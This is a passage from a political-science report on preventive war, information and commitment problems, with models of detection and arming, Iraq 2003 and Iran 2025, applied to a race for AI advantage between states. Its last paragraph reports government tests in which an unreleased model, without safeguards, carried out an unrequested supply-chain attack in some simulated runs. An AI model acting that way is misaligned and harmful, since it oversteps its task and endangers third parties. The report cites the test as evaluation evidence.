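### Two problems in one war

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 seems to have involved both an information problem and a commitment problem, and Streich and Levy (2016) examine them together in *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905*. Fearon used the case to explain why Japan could not reveal how strong its army had become. But Japan also had reason to fear that Russia's position in East Asia would improve with time. Proof of Japan's strength might have persuaded Russia to concede more in 1904, but it could not have bound Russia to respect those concessions once Russia was stronger.

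Quek (2017) found in the laboratory experiments of *Rationalist Experiments on War* that private information made little difference to conflict once power was shifting. This fits the example in which disclosure leaves the chance of war at 0.3. If governments behave in the same way, a leading state whose power is growing quickly should not expect to reduce the risk of war much by proving its strength.

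Fighting also reveals strength, and in models with only an information problem, this is how wars end. In *Information, Commitment, and War*, Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011) found that when a model includes both private information and shifting power, what states learn from fighting can instead prolong the war. If a state becomes more confident that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong, it expands its war aims. Wars can then become less likely to end in a settlement the longer they last.

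In the example with strong and weak rivals, a lagging state that does badly in battle learns that its rival is strong. If strength were the only issue, it would offer better terms and stop fighting. But if strong rivals are also the ones that are growing, it also learns that any settlement will soon become much worse, so it has reason to keep fighting as long as it has some chance of halting that growth. Wolford and colleagues conclude that the patterns theorists expect from a pure information problem, or from a pure commitment problem, should appear only when the other problem is absent. This weakens any confident claim that a limited clash over AI would lead to a settlement by revealing each side's strength.

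### Watching a rival's progress

The examples above give the lagging state one chance to strike, but a real government can wait and look again. Bas and Coe model this with two states that bargain over a stream of benefits. One state already has a new weapon, and it corresponds to the lagging state here because its relative power will fall when its rival gets the weapon too. In each period the rival gets the weapon with probability λ, and neither state can control whether this happens.

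Let p be the holder's chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon, and p′ its chance once both have it. War costs the holder c₁ and its rival c₂ in every period from then on, and δ is the discount factor. Rearranged, Bas and Coe's condition for war is:

[δλ/(1 − δ)] × [(p − p′) − (c₁ + c₂)] > 1 − (p − c₁)

The left side is the holder's expected loss from its rival's success, minus what war would destroy. The right side is the most the rival could offer today, by conceding everything, minus what the holder could get by fighting. If the holder's chance of victory would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, war costs each side 0.1 and δ is 0.9, war follows when the rival's chance of success is more than about 11 per cent per period. If the holder's chance of victory would fall by less than 0.2, the joint cost of war, war does not follow however likely the rival is to succeed.

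In this model, a very large shift does not cause war if it is unlikely to happen soon. Bas and Coe conclude that war is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and durable. Because states act on what they expect, they may start a preventive war over a shift that would never have happened, or do nothing before one that does happen.

In practice, the chance of success usually rises as a programme advances. This gives the holder a reason to wait, since waiting postpones the costs of war, but it risks acting too late if its rival succeeds early. The holder has the strongest reason to attack when its rival is about to succeed, and it will know when that is if it can follow every step. If it sees nothing, it can never be certain that success is near and may never feel an urgent need to act. Visible fast progress therefore makes an attack more likely, and a state that is close to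 success has good reason to hide it.

Bas and Coe apply this to the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. Officials in the Truman administration seriously considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union but never carried one out. Historians usually attribute this to a lack of troops and bombs, or to moral objections. Bas and Coe add that American leaders thought they had time. In the middle and late 1940s, intelligence analysts thought the first Soviet bomb test would most likely come in 1953, with a low probability of one in 1951 or 1952. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949. American analysts had underestimated how much spies helped the Soviet programme, and some wrongly believed that the United States had cornered the market in fissile material.

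Once the United States decided to rearm, it needed only about two years. Bas and Coe take this as a sign that it could have prepared for war earlier if the matter had seemed urgent. They accept that they cannot tell from their model whether the costs of war alone would have prevented an attack. The case is good evidence that a government can misjudge a rival's progress by years, but weaker evidence that a correct estimate would have led to war.

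Rivals in AI may be closer to another case in the model, where neither state has the new capability yet but one is more likely to get it first. Bas and Coe find that war is possible here too. Their example is the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel was much closer to having a nuclear weapon than Egypt was. On their account, Egypt had a motive for preventive war, and Israel's fear of an attack on its nuclear programme helps explain why it struck first. They note that historians dispute this reading.

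Before a new technology arrives, ignorance about it tends to favour peace. Most new technologies change the balance of power only a little, so states that know nothing about the next one will expect a modest shift. The risk of war is higher when both states know what the next technology is and expect it to change the balance a great deal. If two governments expected this of advanced AI, they could have a motive for war before either had built it.

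### Has uncertainty kept the peace?

In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub (2017) criticized the standard models of preventive war for assuming that states foresee shifts in power. In their model, states estimate future power from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities, and keep revising those estimates. Commitment problems can still cause war in this model, but less often than the standard models predict, and a sudden advantage is less dangerous than earlier theories suggest. Tests on power shifts and wars between states supported the model.

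The belief threshold suggests why uncertainty would help keep the peace when most rivals grow slowly. A lagging state that knows its rival's growth rate would attack in the rare cases where growth is very fast. A state that doesn't know the rate has to act on its average expectation, which those rare cases barely raise, so its belief stays below the threshold and it doesn't attack. The effect reverses when the state already expects fast growth, as in the example with a belief of 0.6, because uncertainty can then lead it to attack a rival that is actually growing slowly.

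A statistical analysis in *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a Vanderbilt University doctoral dissertation, also finds that large power shifts do less to provoke war when states are more uncertain about future military power. Another chapter describes how a growing state can exploit uncertainty by stalling in negotiations while its power increases. Its rival tolerates the delay because it cannot tell deliberate stalling from an unavoidable hold-up.

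*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) measures expected growth in power by using a statistical model to estimate the future chance that each state in a pair would win a war. It finds that a state whose chance is expected to rise is more likely to be attacked by the other. Together with the studies of uncertainty, this suggests that the risk of war depends on how much growth a rival expects as well as how sure it is of that forecast.

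Bas and Schub (2016) argue in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* that states are, on average, more cautious when the outcome of a war is harder to predict. An AI disclosure that made the outcome clearer might remove some of that caution, even if it revealed nothing about the lead's growth.

It is hard to know how far this evidence applies to AI. The studies compare situations in which states were more or less uncertain, and do not observe what happens when one government shows another its secrets. Governments can also project future power from long records of armies and economies, but they have no comparable record of AI capability turning into military power. Their estimates could therefore end up almost anywhere, including above the threshold.

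Some of Bas and Coe's practical advice favours secrecy. They recommend that a great power wanting to avoid causing wars should change its arms supplies to other states slowly and conceal signs of future changes as far as it can, so that the state about to lose out has less reason to attack first. This advice applies to shifts that the losing state cannot deter. Their model also assumes that each side knows the other is seeking the weapon and is unsure only about its progress. Debs and Monteiro study the case where a state can hide its decision to arm.

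## What changes when states cannot see each other arming

Power also shifts when a government decides to build a bomb, a missile force or a military AI system, and its rival may not notice until it is ready. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such military investments, although theorists of preventive war had mostly attributed them to economic growth. Shifts that result from a decision to arm are called endogenous. A rival can deter them with a threat, because the state can choose not to arm, whereas exogenous shifts happen whatever the rival does.

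### The model

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a target may arm and a deterrer may strike to stop it. The target is what this report has called the leading state, and the deterrer is the lagging state. The United States was the lagging state when it invaded Iraq in 2003, even though it was much stronger than Iraq, because an Iraqi bomb would have reduced its advantage.

The basic version has two periods, and the states move in this order:

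1. The leading state decides whether to arm. Arming costs it k today, and the new capability will be ready only in the next period.
2. The lagging state looks for evidence. If its rival is arming, it finds unambiguous proof with probability s, the detection probability. Otherwise it finds nothing conclusive.
3. The lagging state either strikes or proposes a division of today's prize, which the leading state can accept or answer with war.
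4. In the next period, the new capability is ready unless a war has stopped it, and the states bargain again.

Arming takes time, which gives the lagging state a chance to strike before its rival is armed. The lagging state can fail to detect real arming, but it never sees evidence of arming that isn't happening. If it finds nothing, it therefore can't tell whether its rival isn't arming or has hidden its programme well.

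In the earlier two-period example, suppose the leading state's war value rises from 0.3 to 0.8 only if it arms. The lagging state would still lose 0.45 in today's terms from that rise (the effect of arming, e) and 0.2 from a strike (the cost of war, c). The leading state gives up 0.1 to arm.

### Why visible arming does not lead to war

Suppose the lagging state would always see its rival arm, so s is 1. If the rival armed, the lagging state would strike, since losing 0.2 now is better than losing 0.45 later. The leading state can foresee that the strike would come before the weapon was ready, so it would lose 0.1 by arming and gain nothing. It therefore doesn't arm, and the lagging state, which can see that, doesn't strike.

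If arming would take only 0.15 from the lagging state, that state would not strike, because striking would lose it 0.2. The leading state would arm openly, its rival would accept this, and peace would hold in this case too.

The same rise in war value, from 0.3 to 0.8, led to war when the leading state could not stop the growth behind it and today's terms were fixed. Here it does not lead to war, because the leading state can avoid the strike by not building the weapon. This holds only if the leading state believes the threat and a strike could stop the programme.

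Debs and Monteiro's result separates two promises that a leading state might be unable to keep. The first is not to exploit its power once it has it, which was the difficulty in Powell's models. That difficulty remains here, since an armed leading state would still demand 0.8. The second is not to arm. The lagging state doesn't need this second promise when arming is visible, because it can punish arming before the leading state benefits from it, but when arming can be hidden, it can't rely much on the promise and has to guess whether the leading state has kept it.

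War over a shift in power that threats could deter therefore requires both an information problem and a commitment problem. The lagging state must fear what an armed rival would do and be unable to tell whether the rival is arming. Inspectors can help make a promise not to arm credible but can't do much for a promise not to exploit power, so inspection is a more promising remedy for secret weapons programmes than for ordinary economic growth.

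### The detection threshold

Now suppose that detection is imperfect and that the lagging state strikes only if it finds proof. A leading state that arms gets away with it with probability 1 − s, so it can expect to gain (1 − s)e. If that is no more than the cost of arming, it won't try. Peace is certain if either of these conditions holds:

e ≤ c, or (1 − s)e ≤ k

Under the first, the shift is not worth a war. Rearranging the second gives the detection probability that peace requires, s ≥ 1 − k/e. With an effect of 0.45 and a cost of arming of 0.1, the minimum is about 0.78. Imperfect detection can be enough because a leading state will not spend 0.1 on a secret programme with less than a 22 per cent chance of going unseen.

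The cost of war affects only whether the lagging state would strike a rival it knew to be arming, and it does not appear in this threshold. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of arming. If that cost fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the threshold would rise to about 0.96. A weapon that needs a huge, expensive plant is both easier to spot and, because of its cost, easier to deter than one a state can make cheaply from things it already owns.

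Below the threshold, neither state can settle on a predictable policy. If the lagging state never struck without proof, the leading state would arm. If the leading state always armed, the lagging state would strike even without proof, and then arming would be pointless. If the leading state therefore never armed, the lagging state would have no reason to strike without proof, and arming would pay again. The only stable outcome is one in which each side is unpredictable. The leading state arms with probability a, and after ambiguous evidence the lagging state keeps the peace with probability r:

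a = c / [(1 − s)e + sc]

r = k / [(1 − s)e]

The value of a makes the lagging state indifferent between striking and waiting when it has found nothing. It then believes the rival is arming with probability c/e, or 0.44 in the example. The value of r makes the leading state indifferent between arming and not arming. The probabilities can describe what each government is unable to predict about the other, since no cabinet decides on war at random.

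In 100 such pairs of states with s = 0.5, the leading state arms in about 62. In 31 of those, the lagging state finds proof and strikes. It finds no proof in the other 69 pairs, where 31 of the leading states are arming and 38 are not. It still strikes in about 56 per cent of the 69, which adds 38 wars, 17 against states that were arming and 21 against states that were not. The probability of war is therefore 0.69, and about 31 per cent of the wars are mistaken preventive wars, fought against a state that was not arming.

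The formulas give a less comfortable result when s varies and everything else stays the same.

| Detection probability | Chance that the leading state arms | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken | Chance that the leading state ends up armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 56% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 46% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 31% | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 4% | 0.17 |
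| 0.78 or more | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

In this model, raising the detection probability from 0 to 0.75 almost eliminates mistaken wars, but the overall chance of war falls only from 0.78 to 0.62. Better detection makes finding nothing more reassuring, so the lagging state becomes less willing to strike without proof, and the leading state arms more often. Partial transparency therefore mostly changes who gets attacked, from states that have not armed to states that have. Once the detection probability reaches about 0.78, both arming and war disappear.

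Neither state gains from transparency that falls short of the threshold. Below it, the lagging state expects a total of 1.13 over the two periods, the same as from striking at once. Above it, the lagging state expects 1.33. The leading state expects 0.57 in both cases, because the lagging state makes the offers and never gives it more than its war value. As in the first disclosure example, an innocent leading state therefore gains nothing by letting inspectors in. Inspections are worth 0.2 to the lagging state if they are good enough to cross the threshold, and nothing otherwise. A leading state with more bargaining power would keep some of that gain and have a better reason to cooperate.

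In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, Benson and Wen (2012) also compare what happens when states can arm secretly with what happens when inspectors can verify what they do. They find limited conditions under which leaving a rival in doubt is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would help one side without hurting the other. Doubt can deter an attack without anyone paying for a weapon. Under other conditions, it leads to arming and conflict.

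### How long a strike disarms the rival

In the two-period version, a strike has to hold the leading state back only once. Debs and Monteiro also study an infinite-horizon version, in which the states keep bargaining and how long a strike disarms the target matters. They conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming.

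The lagging state will accept a greater risk of being wrong when a strike would disarm its rival for longer, because the strike would prevent a larger loss. If a strike at the same cost of 0.2 saved it 0.9 instead of 0.45, the lagging state would be willing to strike even if it put the probability that its rival had armed at only 0.22. Because the lagging state would be more willing to strike, the leading state would arm less often, with probability 0.36 instead of 0.62 when s is 0.5. War would be slightly less likely, at 0.64, but 56 per cent of wars would be mistaken.

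A strike that set a programme back by only a few months would have the opposite effect. The lagging state would expect to have to strike again soon, so it would want stronger evidence before attacking. This explains why a very powerful state might attack a much weaker one on poor evidence. Its power makes a lasting result more likely and limits the losses from war.

### Guessing how far a programme has got

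In Debs and Monteiro's model, the lagging state does not know whether its rival is arming. Often a state is fairly sure that its rival is arming and wants to know how close the rival is to success. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models this second problem. It extends their earlier work on the spread of weapons, in which neither state could control when the rival got the weapon. In the newer model, the rival chooses whether to pursue the weapon, and the other state sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly.

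In the model, the rival's weapons programme must pass through two stages, and its progress is partly luck. In each period the observer may learn which stage the programme has reached, or nothing. It always finds out if the rival succeeds. Without a deal, the rival has no reason to hold back, since a weapon would bring it better terms and restraint would bring no reward. Bas and Coe prove in their online appendix that the rival won't hold back in the case where the observer would attack a programme it knew to be in the second stage. The observer waits as long as it thinks the programme is probably in the first stage. It attacks if it learns the programme has reached the second, or if it has gone long enough without news.

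How alarming it is to go without news depends on which stage is harder. Let ε be the chance per period of completing the first stage and λ the chance of completing the second. After i periods without news, the observer's estimate that the programme is in its second stage is:

S / [(1 − ε)ⁱ + S], where S is the sum of ε(1 − ε)ⁱ⁻ʲ(1 − λ)ʲ for j from 1 to i

The term (1 − ε)ⁱ is the chance that the programme is still in the first stage, and S is the chance that it has completed the first stage but not the second. Suppose ε is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, so the second and last stage is the harder one. An observer who starts out certain that the rival's programme is in its first stage will put the chance that it has reached the second at about 77 per cent after five periods without news and 94 per cent after ten.

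If λ is 0.5 instead, the estimate never rises above about 43 per cent. A programme that had completed the first stage would probably have produced a weapon by now, and everyone would know. So the absence of a weapon is some evidence that the rival is still in the first stage. In general, when the last stage is easier than the first, the estimate levels off at ε(1 − λ)/[λ(1 − ε)].

Much therefore depends on luck. A rival may succeed before the observer is worried, much as the Soviet Union did in 1949. The observer may discover a programme near completion and attack at once. Or it may grow suspicious, prepare for war, and then learn that the programme is still rudimentary, so the crisis fades and the waiting starts again. Two governments with the same interests and forces could get different outcomes depending on when a technical problem was solved or when a spy reported.

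Bas and Coe's model can also produce wars that look mistaken afterwards. In their model, the rival is pursuing the weapon and the observer misjudges how close it is to success, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's, the rival may have no programme at all. Inspectors would have to show that a programme is far from success to prevent the first mistake, and that no programme exists to prevent the second.

Historical evidence gives the model some support. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that Bas and Coe examined 219 cases in which a state might have attacked a nuclear programme in peacetime. States attacked preventively in about 6 per cent of the cases where the programme was estimated to be less than four years from success, and in 1.9 per cent of the others. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider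 an attack when they thought the programme was close to success.

These figures fit a watch-and-wait policy, though attacks were so rare that a few more or fewer would change the comparison. They also show how often governments tolerated a programme they believed was close to success. An intelligence agency may look hardest at the states its government already considers most dangerous. If so, the estimate would be partly a result of existing hostility as well as a cause of the attack.

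Better monitoring has mixed effects here too. An observer with good intelligence is more likely to catch a programme in its last stage. But it is also more likely to learn that a programme is still at an early stage and relax, and the rival may then make fast progress unseen. Bas and Coe conclude that improving monitoring or delaying a programme can encourage proliferation. The mechanism differs from the one in the table, where better detection made the lagging state less willing to strike without proof, but both results suggest that a little more transparency does not always help.

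The two models disagree about whether the risk of being caught can stop a state from arming, which matters more for policy. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the leading state stops if it is likely enough to be caught. In Bas and Coe's model without a deal, it never stops, because the observer has tolerated the early stages and gives it nothing for restraint. Visibility by itself then only helps the observer decide when to attack. In later work, Bas and Coe find that a deal to end a programme is possible only if there would otherwise be damaging conflict. Such deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when the observer believes it is almost finished. A late deal has to be more generous, and a state that expects one may turn down an early deal and keep building.

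### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration justified the war largely by the danger that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. After the invasion, American searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. As far as nuclear arming is concerned, the invasion therefore looks like a mistaken preventive war.

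The 2003 Iraq War matches the model's conditions fairly well. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have limited what the United States could do in the Gulf, so the effect of arming would have been large. American leaders expected the war to be short and regime change to disarm Iraq for good. Detection was also poor, as UN weapons inspectors had left the country in 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Inspectors had failed to find a large secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, which gave American officials a reason to doubt any later report that found nothing.

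In an exchange published as *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War*, Debs and Monteiro argue that a strictly rationalist theory can account for the invasion of Iraq. They reject the common view that misperception and irrational behaviour in Washington and Baghdad caused it.

The other party to the exchange, the political scientist David Lake, had used the Iraq War in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) to argue that bargaining theory needs either considerable amendment or different core assumptions. He did not think private information was an important obstacle to a deal. He thought both governments had caused their own failures of information by forming self-deluding beliefs. He also criticised the theory for leaving out the costs of governing a defeated country and the influence of domestic interest groups, and he called for a behavioural theory of war.

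The worked example shows how much this disagreement matters. A lagging state initially puts the probability that its rival is arming at 0.62, and it has a 0.5 chance of detecting arming if it occurs. Looking and finding nothing should lower its estimate to 0.44, at which point it is indifferent between war and peace. A government that drew no conclusion from finding nothing would keep its estimate at 0.62 and strike. If the first government also chose war, the two would look much the same from outside, since neither had proof.

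The two explanations differ in how they account for the inspections. Between November 2002 and March 2003, inspectors in Iraq found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion went ahead. Debs and Monteiro can argue that these inspections were too weak to change a rational estimate much, given what inspectors had missed before 1991, while Lake can argue that officials were no longer willing to change their minds. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what evidence would have led the administration to call off the war, which cannot be inferred from the outcome alone.

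Lake's point about the costs of occupation seems harder to answer. The model assumes that the lagging state knows the cost of war. If American leaders expected the war to cost 0.2 when a sober estimate would have been 0.5, invading would have looked rational but been a bad choice even if Iraq was certainly arming, because 0.5 exceeds the 0.45 at stake. Better evidence about Iraqi weapons would not have corrected that error. In their reply to Lake, *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro accept that the two sides agree on a good deal, but say they still differ over how much of the war their theory explains.

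Iraq had nothing to hide and might have avoided an invasion by proving it, but Saddam Hussein told American interrogators after his capture that he had worried about looking weak to Iran. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists doubt as one of three ways a state without a bomb can gain influence from a nuclear programme, along with the prospect that it will build one and the prospect of a delayed attack. Adding a third state to Debs and Monteiro's two-player model would strengthen its conclusion, because an innocent leading state, which already gains little from openness, would then also risk looking weak to the third state.

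The war is therefore consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it, because a model in which states sometimes fight and sometimes don't after ambiguous evidence can fit almost any single case. A better test would compare many suspected programmes to see whether stronger states with better prospects of lasting disarmament attacked on weaker evidence.

### Iran in 2025

Inspectors had been away from Iraq for years, but Iran's declared nuclear sites were under inspection when Israel and the United States attacked them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, had been reporting the size of Iran's uranium stockpile every few months. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board of governors found that Iran had breached its obligations to the inspectors. Israel began attacking the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the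 nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

Iran was not the first inspected state to suffer such an attack. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann studied attacks on nuclear programmes and serious plans for them. According to the study's introduction, many of the targets were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. Iran and these earlier cases refute the claim that states don't attack programmes that inspectors can visit.

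Debs and Monteiro claim only that peace prevails when the decision to arm is perfectly transparent, and Iran's was not. Inspectors could measure the uranium Iran had declared. But in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the wider checks it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear agreement, and the IAEA said it could no longer account for the centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) Iran had built. The agency also could not observe a decision to make a bomb. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said after the attack began that it had no proof of a systematic effort to make one.

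The stockpile also made detection harder. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the war started. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work was already done. The detection probability is the chance of getting unambiguous evidence before a weapon is ready. Inspectors who would have caught a two-year effort in time might not catch one whose last step took a few weeks, even if they had weighed every kilogram at their previous visit. A programme can therefore become less transparent, in the model's sense, even when inspections stay the same.

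This defence of the theory has limits. Iran openly enriched uranium to 60 per cent for four years, and the stockpile was itself a source of power. Israeli and American leaders had repeatedly threatened to use force. In the model, a leading state facing a credible threat would not have started such a programme, or would have stopped it, but Iran started and did not stop.

One explanation is that the cost of attacking Iran fell. For years, an attack risked heavy retaliation from Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and had to get past Iranian air defences. Israel badly damaged both in 2024. In the example's terms, suppose a strike once cost 0.5, more than the 0.45 at stake, so the leading state could safely build in the open. If the cost then fell to 0.2, the partly built programme would become worth attacking. This can't happen in Debs and Monteiro's basic model, which holds the cost of war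 fixed. It could happen between two governments that saw each other's programmes perfectly but did not foresee how a nearby war would turn out.

Iran may also have thought that a large stockpile would get it a better agreement. Iran was in talks with the United States when Israel attacked, and Bas and Coe's later work suggests that a state near success can expect more generous terms than one just beginning. Their 2016 model fits the timing of the war better than Debs and Monteiro's, because the observing state tolerates a programme until success looks close. In that model, inspections that show a programme approaching its last stage can lead to an attack.

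How one classifies the war depends on what counts as arming. If the stockpile counts, Iran is a case of visible arming that threats failed to deter. If only a decision to build a bomb counts, and Iran had not made one, then the attack was a mistaken preventive war under uncertainty, much as Debs and Monteiro would expect. The same doubt would arise if a state built an AI system for civilian use but could quickly convert it to military use. Either way, Iran is good evidence that inspecting facilities is not enough when the last step is short and inspectors can't see intentions. It is weaker evidence against the claim that full transparency about arming would bring peace, because nobody had full transparency in this case.

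After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025 and inspectors left the country. In September Iran and the agency agreed on how to resume inspections, but the agreement collapsed that autumn after the UN reimposed sanctions. In November the agency reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium since the attack. A strike meant to delay Iran's nuclear program had thus lowered the probability of detecting whatever Iran did next. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a lower probability of detection makes a state more likely to strike without proof after a search finds nothing, which raises the share of wars that are mistaken.

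## What a lagging state can learn about an AI lead

Inspectors could weigh Iran's declared uranium and work out how much more enrichment a bomb would need, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how far an AI programme is from a military advantage. A lagging state has to estimate its rival's trajectory from what the rival reveals or fails to hide, and from its refusals to reveal more.

### What silence implies

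As the threshold example showed, a lagging state that is close to striking can take silence as a sign of fast growth, because a slow-growing leader would have offered proof of its slow growth. The same reasoning applies when there are many possible growth rates, through a process economists call unravelling. The slowest-growing leader discloses first, so that the lagging state does not mistake it for an average one. The average growth rate among the silent leaders then rises, which gives the next slowest a reason to disclose, and this continues until only the fastest has nothing to gain by disclosing.

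Unravelling stops early if some slow-growing states cannot or will not supply proof. In the earlier example, the lagging state strikes if it puts the probability of fast growth above about 0.38. Suppose its initial estimate is 0.25 and its rival discloses nothing. If one in five slow-growing states would have proved that its growth was slow, silence raises the estimate only to 0.29 and peace holds. If half would have, silence raises it to 0.40 and the lagging state strikes, even though 60 per cent of silent states are growing slowly. Staying silent therefore becomes more dangerous as more slow-growing states disclose, so an international custom of publishing AI test results could endanger a government that had some other reason to keep quiet.

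A leading state would struggle to prove that its AI lead is growing slowly, because it would have to rule out hidden sources of faster growth. It can open a data centre to inspectors, but it can't easily show that it has no others, or that none of its researchers has found a much better training method. It also may not know how fast its own AI will improve, because nobody can be sure what the next training run will produce.

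The proof may also expose other secrets. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that Iraq did so because it believed the United States would use the resulting transparency in its attempts to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, not because it had weapons to hide. Anyone who inferred hidden weapons from the obstruction was applying the unravelling argument where it did not hold.

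### Why a strong state may look weak

A state that says little about its strength may also be planning to surprise an opponent. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) starts with China's entry into the Korean War. In autumn 1950 China wanted to stop American forces from advancing through North Korea, and an open show of force might have deterred them. Instead it secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into the country, marching them at night and hiding them by day. In late November the American command still estimated that it faced no more than about 70,000. The Chinese counterattack defeated the American offensive, but the secrecy that made this possible had also made China's earlier warnings easy to dismiss.

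In Slantchev's model, a state that knows its own strength makes a demand. Its rival either accepts or goes to war, and can pay to mobilise more forces before fighting. Mobilising is worth the money only against a strong opponent. A strong state therefore wants its rival to think it is strong during bargaining but weak once they are at war.

In an invented example, two states dispute a prize worth 1. A strong leading state would beat an unprepared rival with probability 0.9 and a prepared one with probability 0.6. A weak leading state would beat an unprepared rival with probability 0.2 and a prepared one with probability 0.15. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.05, and mobilising lowers the lagging state's payoff by 0.1, so the lagging state mobilises only if it thinks the probability that the leading state is strong is above 0.2.

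In one equilibrium of this game (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing), a strong leading state sometimes demands 0.75 and sometimes 0.39, because both demands are worth about 0.57 to it. Demanding 0.75 reveals its strength and leads to war against a prepared lagging state 88 per cent of the time. Demanding 0.39, as a weak leading state would, hides its strength and leads to war against an unprepared lagging state 40 per cent of the time. If the lagging state initially believes there is a 0.3 chance that the leading state is strong, a strong leading state hides its strength about 58 per cent of the time.

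In this model, the strong state hides less often when surprise gives it a larger advantage. If its chance of beating an unprepared rival rose from 0.9 to 0.95, it would hide about 47 per cent of the time. The lagging state would have more to lose from being unprepared, so it would mobilise on weaker suspicion, and the strong state would have to make an even smaller demand to avoid alarming it.

Slantchev's model deals with current strength rather than growth, but it gives a lagging state another reason not to infer much from a rival's silence. A rival that makes modest demands and doesn't boast may be weak, or it may be hiding an advantage.

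### When states reveal what they have

The secret weapons that states choose to reveal give some idea of which AI capabilities a rival might hear about. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) suggests that a government should consider how unique a capability is and how easily an opponent could counter it. The government should conceal a unique capability that an opponent could easily counter, and it can reveal a replaceable one if the opponent would be slow to respond. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) applies this to long peacetime competitions, where the political gains from revealing a capability may justify losing some effectiveness in battle.

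During the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret because the Soviets might make their submarines quieter if they found out. A spy ring eventually told them, and the United States took years to recover some of the lost ability. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

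By these criteria, a leading state would hide an AI system that had found flaws in its rival's military software, since the rival could fix them. It would have less reason to hide its computing capacity, because a rival can't make a data centre less useful just by knowing about it. But a rival could also respond to a growing lead with a preventive strike. If the leading state fears one, it has reason to hide even capabilities that its rival couldn't otherwise counter.

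Revealing a capability may also help others copy it. In *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this risk of technological diffusion. With AI, a rival could learn where to invest just from hearing that a method works.

A state can reduce these risks by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long. The United States seems to have done it with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them false details. In some fields, AI makes it easier to show a capability without revealing what produces it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October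 2026). Many came with proofs that a computer program can check, so mathematicians can judge some of the results without seeing the model. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

A convincing display of this kind proves that a state is strong today. *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) describes another way to prove this, in which a strong state deliberately reduces its combat effectiveness because it can still fight better under that handicap than a weak one could. A rival can't learn much from either method about how strong the state will be in two years.

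### Signs that outsiders can see

**Data centres and power use.** The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A rival can photograph such a site from space and estimate its power use from its cooling equipment and grid connections. A state's working sites are evidence of its present strength, because they limit how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run. Sites under construction are better evidence of its trajectory, since they show roughly how much capacity will come into use over the next year or two.

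Outsiders can't see how the owner uses that capacity. The owner could use the same building to train a military planning system or to answer questions from the public. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service.

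**Chip purchases.** Chip orders come before finished buildings, so they are mainly evidence about trajectory. They are also less reliable, because a company may resell the chips, leave them idle for lack of electricity, or rent capacity in another country. The number of chips is also a weak guide to what their owner will achieve with them, since Chinese firms such as DeepSeek have built competitive models despite American export controls.

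Anyone can test a model once its developer releases it, so releases are some of the best evidence of present strength. They give only a lower limit, however, because developers often restrict what the public version will do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 in a form that refuses advanced cyber requests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier copy without those safeguards, and the model carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). A rival government without that access would have to guess what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

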